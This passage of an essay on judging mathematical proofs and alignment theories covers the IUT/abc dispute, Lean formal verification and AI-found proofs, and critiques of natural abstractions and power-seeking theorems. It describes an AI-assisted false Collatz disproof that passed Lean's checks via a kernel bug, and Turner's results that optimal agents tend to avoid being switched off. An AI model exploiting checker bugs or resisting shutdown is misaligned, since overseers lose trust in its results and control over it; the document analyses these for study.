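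Prize money hasn't resolved the dispute either. ZEN University's *Establishment of International Award for IUT Theory* (2023) announced a yearly prize of $20,000 to $100,000 for the best paper developing the theory. Nobuo Kawakami, founder of the media company Dwango, also offered $1 million for the first paper to show an inherent flaw in it. Nobody seems to have won the $1 million. Critics shouldn't have to show an inherent flaw, because a proof fails if a necessary step is unjustified, even if nobody can show that the step is false.

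### Two attempts to formalise the theory

ZEN University, a Japanese online university, also runs Project LANA, which aims to check IUT in Lean. The team started work in earnest in September 2024 but kept the project secret until March 2026. Fumiharu Kato leads it. The other core members are Hoshi, Kedlaya, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, and about seven younger mathematicians also take part. Commelin and Topaz had led the team that checked a difficult theorem of Scholze's in Lean.

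The team spent more than a year trying to understand the theory, with Hoshi explaining it, and got stuck between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. Topaz says they can now state the obstacle precisely enough to write it in Lean, but haven't got past it. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the team found in its July interim report that the original papers don't clearly explain why two calculations are "tautologically equivalent". The team is suspending judgment on whether this is a real gap or its own members have failed to understand the argument.

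LANA partly agrees with Scholze and Stix, according to passages from its report that appear in a comment on Woit's *Various and Sundry* (2026). The team accepts that the loop of conversions doesn't work and that fixing it would ruin the proof, but it doesn't think Mochizuki's argument has to go around that loop. It thinks the argument depends on a different compatibility condition, which it calls "not manifestly false" but can't prove. Kedlaya had already concluded that the apparent contradiction came from a miscommunication.

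Woit thinks this changes nothing and that the journal's refereeing failed, because LANA found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had said there was a problem. He is right about the published proof, since a condition that nobody can prove leaves it incomplete. But LANA's reading makes it less certain that the proof is beyond repair. The report is unusually credible on this point because one of Mochizuki's closest colleagues spent over a year explaining the step to a sympathetic team, and Hoshi concedes that many members still feel there is "some insurmountable wall there".

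Mochizuki has a separate Lean project with Hoshi and others. In April 2026 he reported that it was in the early, "skeletal" part of the first of five stages, and that the code wasn't ready for release. He considers the logic of the disputed step simple, and mainly wants to use Lean to communicate it. He splits the step at an intermediate statement, "Theorem 3.11.5", and the skeletal code covers only the part from there to Corollary 3.12. Lean could confirm that the corollary follows if Theorem 3.11.5 is assumed, but the difficulty may have moved into that assumption.

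Failure to formalise Mochizuki's proof of abc won't settle whether the proof is correct. The mathematician Timothy Chow pointed out in a comment on Woit's 2025 post that Mochizuki could always blame the people doing the formalising, and that no software can show that someone who claims to have a proof doesn't have one. The only way to refute him in Lean would be to disprove abc itself, and Chow doubts anyone believes a disproof exists. A complete formal proof, however, would immediately establish that abc is true.

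### A possible proof from elsewhere

That may happen without IUT. On 7 December 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of abc and many other famous problems in number theory. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that Alpöge and a colleague had worked "heavily heavily" with the company's AI model, Claude, and that some people were already calling the result historic.

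As of 8 December, Alpöge had released 41 Lean files but not the proofs, according to Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026). Hunt (2026), in *Levent Alpöge*, describes them as statement files with "sorry" placeholders, which in Lean mark where a proof is missing. Outsiders can therefore read exactly what Alpöge claims to have proved, but they cannot check the argument yet.

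If the proofs appear and pass the tests for AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), mathematicians could know that abc is true before most of them understand why. They still wouldn't know whether Mochizuki had proved it. A correct proof would rule out a disproof of abc, the only thing that could formally refute him, but far fewer people would then care whether his proof was right.

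### What alignment lacks

The numbers of readers for Perelman and Mochizuki in this table are rough guesses:

| | Perelman | Hales | Mochizuki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 68 pages | 250 pages and 3 GB of programs and data | About 500 pages, later 720 |
| Qualified readers | Dozens | 12 referees | One or two dozen, mostly close to Mochizuki |
| Time to a verdict | Under 4 years | 5 years to "99 percent", 16 to a formal proof | No agreed verdict after 14 years |
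| What produced it | Three teams wrote out the details | A panel, then a proof assistant | Most experts doubt the proof because of one disputed step |

Length explains little about how these proofs were received. Perelman's proof was the shortest, but other people needed about a thousand pages to write it out in full. Unfamiliar vocabulary and whether readers got something they could use early on seem to have mattered more. Tao found it bizarre that, after more than 300 pages of set-up, no smaller part of IUT seemed to have an interesting consequence outside the theory.

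In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, Thurston described proving a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. His papers did little to help readers understand how he thought, and people began to leave the field. He learned from this, and when he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into sharing the background and ways of thinking. Many others joined in. He argued that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think carefully and critically about each other's ideas, rather than because they check formal arguments.

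Thurston's account explains why many mathematicians expect the author to do the convincing, although acceptance doesn't make a theorem true and a small circle can convince itself of a mistake. Mochizuki complains that people won't study his papers until they are confident that the theory is correct, but can't understand its logic without studying them. Landry's and Sandberg's collaborators faced much the same difficulty when they were asked to trust that learning the model would be worth their time. Perelman explained rather little, but he didn't have to ask for much trust, because a specialist who read seven pages already had a new theorem. An author can't always offer a new theorem so early, but can at least produce a small result that is useful on its own, and answer directly when several competent readers get stuck at the same place.

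Even the IUT dispute has advantages that most alignment disputes lack. David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé stated the abc conjecture in 1985, long before Mochizuki's preprints, so he could not have adjusted the question to suit his answer. Alignment researchers often choose the question and the answer together. Readers of the "tame" agent theorem, for example, have to decide whether changing few variables is the right goal. A verified proof of abc would also give mathematicians what they wanted, whereas someone who has verified an alignment theorem still has to ask whether it matches the informal claim and would help with real systems.

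Mochizuki and his critics also accept the same standard of proof. They agree that Corollary 3.12 has to follow from the earlier steps, but disagree about whether it does. Ellen and Christiano, by contrast, couldn't agree on how much support Landry's claim needed. Philosophical proposals can't always meet a mathematical standard, and rejecting them all for that would be a mistake. But their authors could say in advance what kind of counterexample or missing step would make them withdraw the main claim.

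Scholze and Stix narrowed hundreds of pages down to one inequality, and LANA got stuck in the same place years later even though it disagreed with part of their analysis. Alignment proposals can sometimes be narrowed down this way too, as with Kocurek's work on impossible suppositions, but it takes people who know the subject and have a lot of time. LANA has about 12 members, who worked for a year and a half before announcing where they were stuck. A team that size for one alignment theory would need all eight people in the active agent foundations organisations and four more.

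## What a computer-checked proof settles

Computers can now do much of the checking that wore out Hales's referees. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a formal version of a proof about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work took 24 days. A month later, mathematicians checked an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the day it came out. If an alignment proposal contains theorems, checking their proofs may soon be the easiest part of evaluating it.

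### How a proof assistant works

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, according to Lean FRO's *About*, a page by the non-profit that now develops it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Checking a theorem in Lean involves three things:

1. The author writes the theorem as a formal statement, in a programming language that leaves nothing to interpretation. Every term in it needs a formal definition too. Many definitions come from Mathlib, a large library that experts have checked.
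2. The author, or an AI model, writes a formal proof. This is usually a series of short commands, which Lean expands into a full proof with every step explicit.
3. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step of the expanded proof against a fixed set of rules.

The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* use 2 + 2 = 4 as an example. The command "decide" expands into a tiny proof, and the kernel does the arithmetic while checking that proof.

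*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as a "small trusted component". The commands and the AI model don't need to be reliable, because the kernel should reject a bad proof. Lean also records every "sorry" as an assumption, so anyone can list a theorem's assumptions and see whether part of its proof is missing.

### Four questions about Lean code

The reference manual for Lean separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means. Lean can answer only the first. In November 2026 the Xena Project, a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, published four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. Slightly shortened from the versions in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, they are:

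1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The post's example for the first question is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if n is 3 or more. The post's Lean version looks right but is false, because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. For example, a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 give 0 + 0 = 0. The statement has to require both a and b to be positive. Requiring only c to be positive wouldn't be enough, since 0³ + 5³ = 5³.

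Lean lets someone state a false version of a theorem, and the mistake would only come to light when nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is harder to notice. If someone accidentally stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for n = 3, the proof would go through, but it would prove a much older and easier theorem.

The same problem can affect a whole release. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 papers of results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, and 290 of them came with Lean code. That is 40 percent, although the Xena post also gives the share as around 45 percent. For about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, OpenAI presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in that paper's Lean code is its Corollary 5.4. Without those 38, at most 252 papers,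 or 35 percent of the release, have Lean code for their main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but someone who hears only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. A kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

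Checking that a formal proof compiles can take a very large computer. The Xena post describes an attempt, at Anthropic's request, to examine Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. The post's author ran out of memory on their own machine, and the code compiled only on a borrowed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The author declined to make any claims about the proof until it had compiled.

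The third question matters because code can compile without proving its headline theorem. The proof might contain a "sorry" or depend on an axiom that its author added, or the code might redefine a familiar term before using it. The Lean manual recommends Comparator for checking proofs that might be misleading, including unreviewed AI-written proofs. Someone the reader trusts writes the theorem's statement in one file, and the prover supplies the proof in another. The user also lists the axioms that the proof may use, according to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Comparator then checks that the statements in the two files match and that the proof uses only the listed axioms.

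Most Lean users allow three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as the same. Mathematicians who use Lean rarely worry about these. An unfamiliar fourth axiom would be a reason to look more closely.

### How much code it takes to read a statement

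Axiom's 15,000-page proof is the one for the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the simple groups are the ones that don't break down any further. The classification says that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles.

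Axiom's AI agents translated this proof into about 43.1 million lines of Lean. They found many small errors in the published work and 34 places where the formal proof had to depart from it in a notable way. Mathematicians had long relied on the proof, so these findings are a good example of why formal checking is useful.

The kernel checks the 43 million lines, so nobody has to read them, but someone still has to read the statement. According to the Xena post, the file that contains it imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and about 5,600 of these contain the definitions that matter. They include the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't have yet. If an expert can check 100 lines an hour, which is only a guess, that's 56 hours of work. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

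The author thinks Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence for the statement. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, were wrong, the real Monster would be a simple group missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could have no valid proof. But if a statement only requires every simple group to be on the list, a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove.

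In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) object to recent calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They are optimistic about AI, but think a badly done effort would probably do lasting damage. Two of the seven, Commelin and Topaz, also work on Project LANA, so they know how long a team can spend understanding a theory before it has anything to write in Lean.

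### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The fourth question is about the one program everyone has to trust. In the Collatz procedure, you halve a whole number if it's even, or triple it and add 1 if it's odd, and then repeat with the result. Starting with 6, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive starting number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it, but it was wrong. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces the error to how Lean's kernel handled nested definitions. Lean lets people define a kind of object partly in terms of itself, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. To handle nested definitions like this, the kernel builds an auxiliary definition. If the original had a parameter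 that none of its data used, the auxiliary definition omitted it, and the kernel never checked what the user had entered for it. Someone could enter nonsense there and prove a contradiction, and therefore anything.

An ordinary user was very unlikely to trigger this bug by accident, because the part of Lean that reads people's files catches the nonsensical entry. Someone had to bypass that part and send the definition straight to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, the exploit worked even with Comparator.

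Nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, also accepted the disproof. The version used was a week old and had a different bug, which its developers had just fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that a second checker is a burden and may fail when it is needed. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all the mistakes that the system found. But later release notes for Lean describe another bug that nanoda also missed. A second kernel helps, but two kernels can make the same mistake,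 just as two screeners can dislike the same notation.

Lean's developers have since added a kernel called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which makes the check slightly circular, and the software that turns con-leche into a running program might still have bugs. The developers therefore also ship a translation of con-leche into another programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely to exist.

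Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. For now, readers of a paper with Lean code are much more likely to encounter a formal statement that doesn't match the paper's claim than a bug in Lean's kernel.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it consisted of 175,187 Lean files totalling about 17 million lines.

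The statement was easy to check this time because Mathlib already had one. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and gives another. According to the statement, if the result is 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Mathlib writes the known zeros as −2(n + 1) for every natural number n. This includes −2 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If they started at 1, the list would begin at −4, and the zero at −2 would make the statement false.

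Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the results of most checks the same day. The table follows his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and times are in UTC.

| Check | What it guards against | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | Broken or missing code | No errors, finished at 16:43 |
| List the axioms | Holes and added assumptions | Only the three standard axioms |
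| Compare Mathlib with the official copy | Altered definitions | Identical |
| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | Code that bypassed the kernel | All accepted by about 18:17 |
| Run nanoda | Bugs in Lean's kernel | Accepted in under 28 minutes |
| Run con-leche | Bugs in either of the other kernels | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Compare the theorems with a trusted file | A changed statement | All five matched |

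The five theorems include a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. This connection is only a minor concern, because the kernels determine the results and anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the run. Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks by the next day and got the same results.

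Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. A "readable" edition is about four times as long.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has written a guide to the part about the zeta function, with help from Claude and two other AI tools. The guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that Rubinstein proves from published theorems. The guide reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses in the language of classical number theory but doesn't prove them, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those.

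Mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could explain why. This is the reverse of Perelman's case, in which specialists understood the main ideas long before they were sure of the proof. The Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to use the hypothesis in another theorem, but anyone who wants to adapt the method to a different problem needs to understand it or have an AI model that can adapt it.

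### STOC's rules for papers their authors may not understand

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now has to plan for correct papers that even their authors can't explain. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* blames AI tools, which make it much easier to produce a paper on an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee expects more mediocre papers too, and it worries about talks where the speaker can't answer basic questions. For its 2027 meeting it adopted five rules as experiments:

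- Each author can submit at most five papers.
- Authors have to give their names, so that they stand behind the work and reviewers can avoid conflicts of interest.
- STOC posts every submission publicly. This discourages unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may both use language models, but have to disclose it.

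In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for a 20 to 30 minute video on the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. Authors can use AI to make the slides, but one of them has to appear on camera and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but those who do may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

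That last rule is harsh, because an important theorem is still important when its author explains it badly, and somebody else might explain it well. But people go to a conference to learn from each other, and a speaker who doesn't understand the work can't teach it. A bigger weakness is that viewers can't interrupt a recorded speaker with questions. An author could rehearse an explanation that a language model wrote, and only a live question would show how little the author understood.

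The rules haven't kept submissions down much. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC's public list has 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take almost 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. That's manageable, and far less time than reading the papers would take. Decisions are due on 1 February 2027, according to the call for papers, so it's too early to say whether the videos help reviewers tell who understands their own work.

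### What Lean could do for alignment theory

Lean can check a theorem about agents as easily as one about numbers if the author defines the agents. Economists also study idealised decision-makers, and Lean FRO's timeline for June 2026 mentions EconLib, Axiom's project to formalise economic theory in Lean.

For example, Lean would reject the proof of the "tame" agent theorem until the author added the missing assumption that nothing changes unless the agent acts. The assumption would then be part of the theorem's statement, where every reader could see it.

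But that repair could introduce a worse problem. Suppose the author has also specified that one of the variables is a clock, which moves forward at every step. No world can contain such a clock and also obey the new assumption. Because the theorems would then be about worlds that can't exist, Lean would correctly accept a proof that tame agents change at most five variables and also a proof that they change exactly a thousand.

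An author can rule out contradictory assumptions by also proving, in Lean, that at least one world and one agent meet all of them. Readers should ask for this proof, especially when the definitions are new, because few people would notice a contradiction in assumptions about ultracontributions as readily as in a theorem about triangles.

The proposals discussed earlier would benefit to different degrees:

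- Lean could check Kosoy and Appel's proofs for infra-Bayesian physicalism. Readers would still have to learn what the bridge transform is and decide whether it's a sensible definition.
- Leake and Persson's formalisation of QACI has no theorems to check. Lean could still confirm that the formulas are well formed, and someone could prove what they return in a case as small as Ana's. That might show whether a forged signature really gets full weight when there's no genuine answer.
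- Formalising functional decision theory would expose its gap about impossible suppositions, but it wouldn't fill it.
- Sandberg's functions on bit strings suit Lean well, but no theorem about them could say how hashy a real AGI would be.

Formalising a theorem does not narrow its relevance gap, because whether a definition describes a real system depends on facts about the world. Formalisation can also move a difficulty into an assumption, as may happen in Mochizuki's Lean project, but in Lean the assumption has to be stated where a reader can find it.

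Authors now do most of the work of getting a proof checked by computer, and that work is getting easier. Taylor provides instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to check their own papers. In the invented screening example, suppose that 12 of the 20 hours in a full reading go into checking proofs. If all 54 surviving proposals came with Lean proofs, readers would save about 650 hours. The real saving would be smaller, because people often don't understand a definition until they have seen it used in a proof.

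Lean code is still a poor reason to give a proposal a full reading. A language model can add a checked theorem to an empty theory about as easily as it can write correct TeX. Suppose an author defines an "agent" as a whole number, calls it "corrigible" if it's even, and defines "cooperation" as addition. Lean will confirm that when two corrigible agents cooperate, the result is corrigible. A screener who skips the proof and reads the three definitions will see the problem in about a minute.

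## Judging whether a correct result helps with alignment

The theorem about cooperating "agents" that were really whole numbers was correct, but it had nothing to do with AI. Few serious results are that empty, so readers have to work out how much they imply. The *relevance gap* is the distance between what a theorem proves and what its author says it implies for real AI systems. A reader can measure it in four steps:

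1. Write down the informal claim, as strongly as the author makes it.
2. Write down the theorem with all its conditions.
3. List every assumption needed to get from the theorem to the claim.
4. Mark which assumptions have evidence, and how good it is.

The resulting list of assumptions is more useful for finding the one with the least support, which is the one most worth testing, than for calculating the chance that the whole argument works. Six independent assumptions at 80 percent each would give the argument about a 26 percent chance. But someone who splits one assumption into three and gives each part 80 percent gets a lower number without having learned anything. The claim might also be true for a reason outside the argument.

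### The natural abstractions programme

An *abstraction* is a summary of something that leaves out most of the detail and keeps what helps with prediction. For example, you can describe a turning gear by its speed and temperature without tracking its atoms. John Wentworth, who offered the infra-Bayes bounty, thinks many different minds learn roughly the same abstractions because the world makes some summaries much more useful than others. If he is right, people might be able to find the concepts they care about inside an AI and direct it towards them.

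Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, broke Wentworth's programme into nine claims. Apart from the background claim that our universe allows good summaries at all, they fall into two groups:

- *Universality* is the idea that most minds use the same abstractions. It includes the claim that these are roughly discrete, so that minds track a gear's speed and its temperature rather than some arbitrary mixture of the two.
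- *Redundant information* is a proposal for what abstractions are mathematically. Any patch of a gear shows how fast the whole gear is turning, so the speed is redundant. The motion of a single atom isn't, because you can't work it out from a distant patch.

The theorem they examined most closely comes from Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is a colour, red or blue, and a shape, circle or square. Everyone passes on the colour perfectly but gets the shape wrong one time in ten. The first listener has the right shape 90 percent of the time, the tenth 55 percent and the twentieth 51 percent, which is hardly better than guessing.

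The theorem covers any chain like this. Each stage can only lose information about the start, and the amount remaining can't fall below zero, so it eventually levels off. From then on, each stage passes on nearly all the information it receives about the start.

Wentworth had cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a fairly small summary, and he once called a claim of this kind "basically proven". But the reviewers point out in an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, that the theorem puts no limit on the summary's size. It still holds if the summary is an entire encyclopedia that everyone in the line passes on without a mistake.

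The theorem's slogan, that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost, can mislead too. Wentworth gives the example of someone who cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, throws the first away, cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. If each cut is typically off by 1 cm, no piece exactly matches the one it copies, but the average length in each round stays within about 1 cm of the original, so some information survives forever. Wentworth described this loophole in the original post but left it out of a later summary, so anyone who read only the summary would think he had proved a stronger theorem than he did.

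Chan and colleagues found other gaps:

- **Representation.** Some scrambling functions are easy to run but practically impossible to reverse. The output contains all the information in the input, but nobody can use it. Two minds could therefore share the same information and still not understand each other.
- **Choice of variables.** If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of one tells you something about the other. If you describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them, the redundancy disappears.
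- **Finite distances.** The theorem concerns infinitely long chains. A gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy, so the useful abstractions are mostly ones that don't survive to infinity.

They also found no theorem showing that different minds learn the same abstractions or that abstractions are discrete. They still thought examples and intuition gave substantial evidence for many of the nine claims, and objected only to counting the theorems as evidence.

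Wentworth agreed about representation and finite distances, and admitted he had been "a bit overexcited" about the claim he had called basically proven. He disagreed about the choice of variables. Physics is local, so he thinks there is a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, and it doesn't mix distant places together. The reviewers weren't convinced, because physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass.

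He also resisted their request for more formal proofs. He thought that formalising an idea before finding the right version of it wastes effort, and that academia rewards work that is easy to defend over work that finds the truth. Putting off formal proofs makes sense while someone is exploring, but it makes less sense once other people are relying on the results. One counterexample is enough to refute a precise claim, but a vague claim has many possible formal versions, and a critic has to refute each of them.

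### What natural latents added

Wentworth and Lorell closed part of the gap in *Natural Latents* (2025). A *latent* is something unobserved that a mind uses to explain what it observes. Suppose two crates always contain the same kind of fruit, either apples or pears, and have nothing else in common. The kind of fruit is a *natural latent* because it meets two conditions. You can find it out by opening either crate, and once you know it, you can't learn anything more about one crate by opening the other.

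Suppose Alice thinks in terms of the kind of fruit, and Bob has some other concept that fully explains why the crates match. The theorem guarantees that Bob's concept determines the kind of fruit, whatever else it includes. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee.

Unlike the telephone theorem, this one gives error bounds for finite cases. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. After you see one batch, your uncertainty about the other result averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

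A natural latent doesn't always exist, though. Suppose the fruit in the two crates is also similar in ripeness, but not identical. The kind of fruit no longer explains everything the crates share, and you can't fully determine from either crate alone what made them similarly ripe. So there is no exact natural latent, and an approximate one is useful only if the similarity it leaves unexplained is small.

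Wentworth's current plan, according to *The Plan* (2025), is to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts, choose a good one as a target, and point the AI's planning at it. Getting from the theorem to that plan takes at least these assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People and the AI make the same predictions about the relevant parts of the world | Fair for everyday objects, poor where the AI predicts much better than people |
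| They divide the world into the same parts | Wentworth's argument from local physics, which the reviewers doubted |
| The AI has concepts that fully explain how those parts are related | Little, though the theorem tolerates small errors |
| The concepts people care about are natural latents | A good argument for temperature, little for human values |
| People can translate the AI's concepts in practice | Some success at finding human concepts in neural networks, but no help from the theorem |
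| Engineers can make the AI pursue a concept they have found | None from this theory |

Of the assumptions the theory itself addresses, the fourth has the least support, because nobody has shown even roughly what the natural latent for a human value would be. One reader of *The Plan* objected that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so they might never be natural concepts for an AI. If so, the plan would fail even though the theorem is true.

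Experiments could settle some of the other rows. Wentworth had tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, and in an image-generating network. The first attempt basically didn't work and the second worked well, but he hadn't written up either by the time of the review. The reviewers suggested looking for the smallest summary of a handwritten digit that, once known, leaves the image's pixels unrelated to each other. If that summary turned out to be which digit it is and the handwriting style, that would be good evidence for the theory.

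### What the review cost

Chan and colleagues did most of what an author could want from outsiders. They checked their understanding with Wentworth in person, sent him a draft, separated their description of his views from their own opinions, and wrote full proofs of two theorems that had lacked them for about a year and a half. Wentworth could then answer the criticisms one by one.

Three people reviewed Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, one of them as part of the SERI MATS training programme. They don't seem to have reported their hours, but the review must have taken a lot of work. One of the three later stood by the criticisms but wasn't sure the review had been very useful, partly because people were discussing natural abstractions less by then. That reviewer would now concentrate on a few key points. Wentworth later handled finite cases much better, but probably not because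 of the review, since he was already working on them when it came out.

### Turner's power-seeking theorems

Some researchers have long suspected that AI agents would seek power whatever their goals, while others reply that machines needn't share human instincts. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) gives a reason to expect this power-seeking that doesn't depend on instincts.

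Suppose an agent can go left, where someone switches it off, or right, where it can choose between two rooms. If the three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them. In four of these the 3 is in one of the rooms, so going right is best for two thirds of the assignments. With 500 rooms on the right, going right would be best for 500 out of every 501 assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simplified environments in which the next state depends only on the current one and the agent's action. If the environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which usually includes not being switched off.

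Many readers took this to mean that trained AI systems will probably try to take power from people. That requires at least four more assumptions:

- Training produces something close to the best possible policy.
- The system ends up wanting the reward that engineers used to train it.
- Engineers choose rewards more or less at random. In the example, someone who wants the agent to accept shutdown can simply pick one of the two assignments with the 3 on the left.
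- Keeping options open means taking power from people, on a catastrophic scale.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, criticized the first assumption early on. He told Turner that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power, so it had little to do with real agents. Turner answered that researchers should solve the simplified problem first. He later wrote that Ngo had been right and that not listening was "a serious error" that had made his work much less impactful.

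Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their version depends instead on whether changing a system's goal can redirect its behaviour. An agent that thinks of a few plans at random and picks the best will still usually go to the right, because most of the plans lead there. Turner thinks this result might apply to realistic systems, but that it still partly makes the mistake of treating reward as what a system wants. He has added warnings about this mistake to the first paper, though he remains proud of that paper.

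In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) focuses on the last assumption. He separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He gives the example that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish the third claim.

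The distinction is good, but some of Thorstad's evidence that AI systems would show similar restraint is weak. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused for sensible reasons. A system with a hidden goal would probably give the same answer, and answering a question is very different from carrying out a long task. Thorstad shows that the argument for catastrophe has a gap, but its conclusion could still be true.

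### Soares's test for plans

Many alignment plans contain no theorem. In July 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried a quicker test on roughly a dozen of them. He asked whether each plan would deal with the difficulty he considered central, which he calls the "sharp left turn". In a sharp left turn, an AI quickly becomes capable in many new areas, but whatever kept it aligned doesn't carry over. He concluded that most of the plans didn't address this.

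The test takes little effort, and it can expose a plan that solves the wrong problem well. But the verdict depends on which difficulty the judge chooses. Christiano, for example, expects AI to improve more gradually, which would let researchers learn from failures in weaker systems. Someone who agrees with him may consider it a minor fault for a plan to ignore the sharp left turn. Later that year, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind made the disagreement easier to discuss by splitting the sharp left turn into three claims: that capabilities will generalise widely, that existing alignment methods will then fail, and that people won't be able to intervene.

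Soares questioned Wentworth at length about his programme, including on a journey of about 36 hours, before publishing a review of it and other plans in March 2023. He shared the hope behind Wentworth's technical ideas but called them "oversold and underwhelming". Wentworth replied that they had talked when he was most optimistic about how widely his mathematics applied, and that he had underestimated how hard the finite cases would be. He doubted that this explained the whole disagreement. Someone else who spoke to Wentworth regularly hadn't felt misled, because Wentworth had always presented the mathematics as tentative in conversation.

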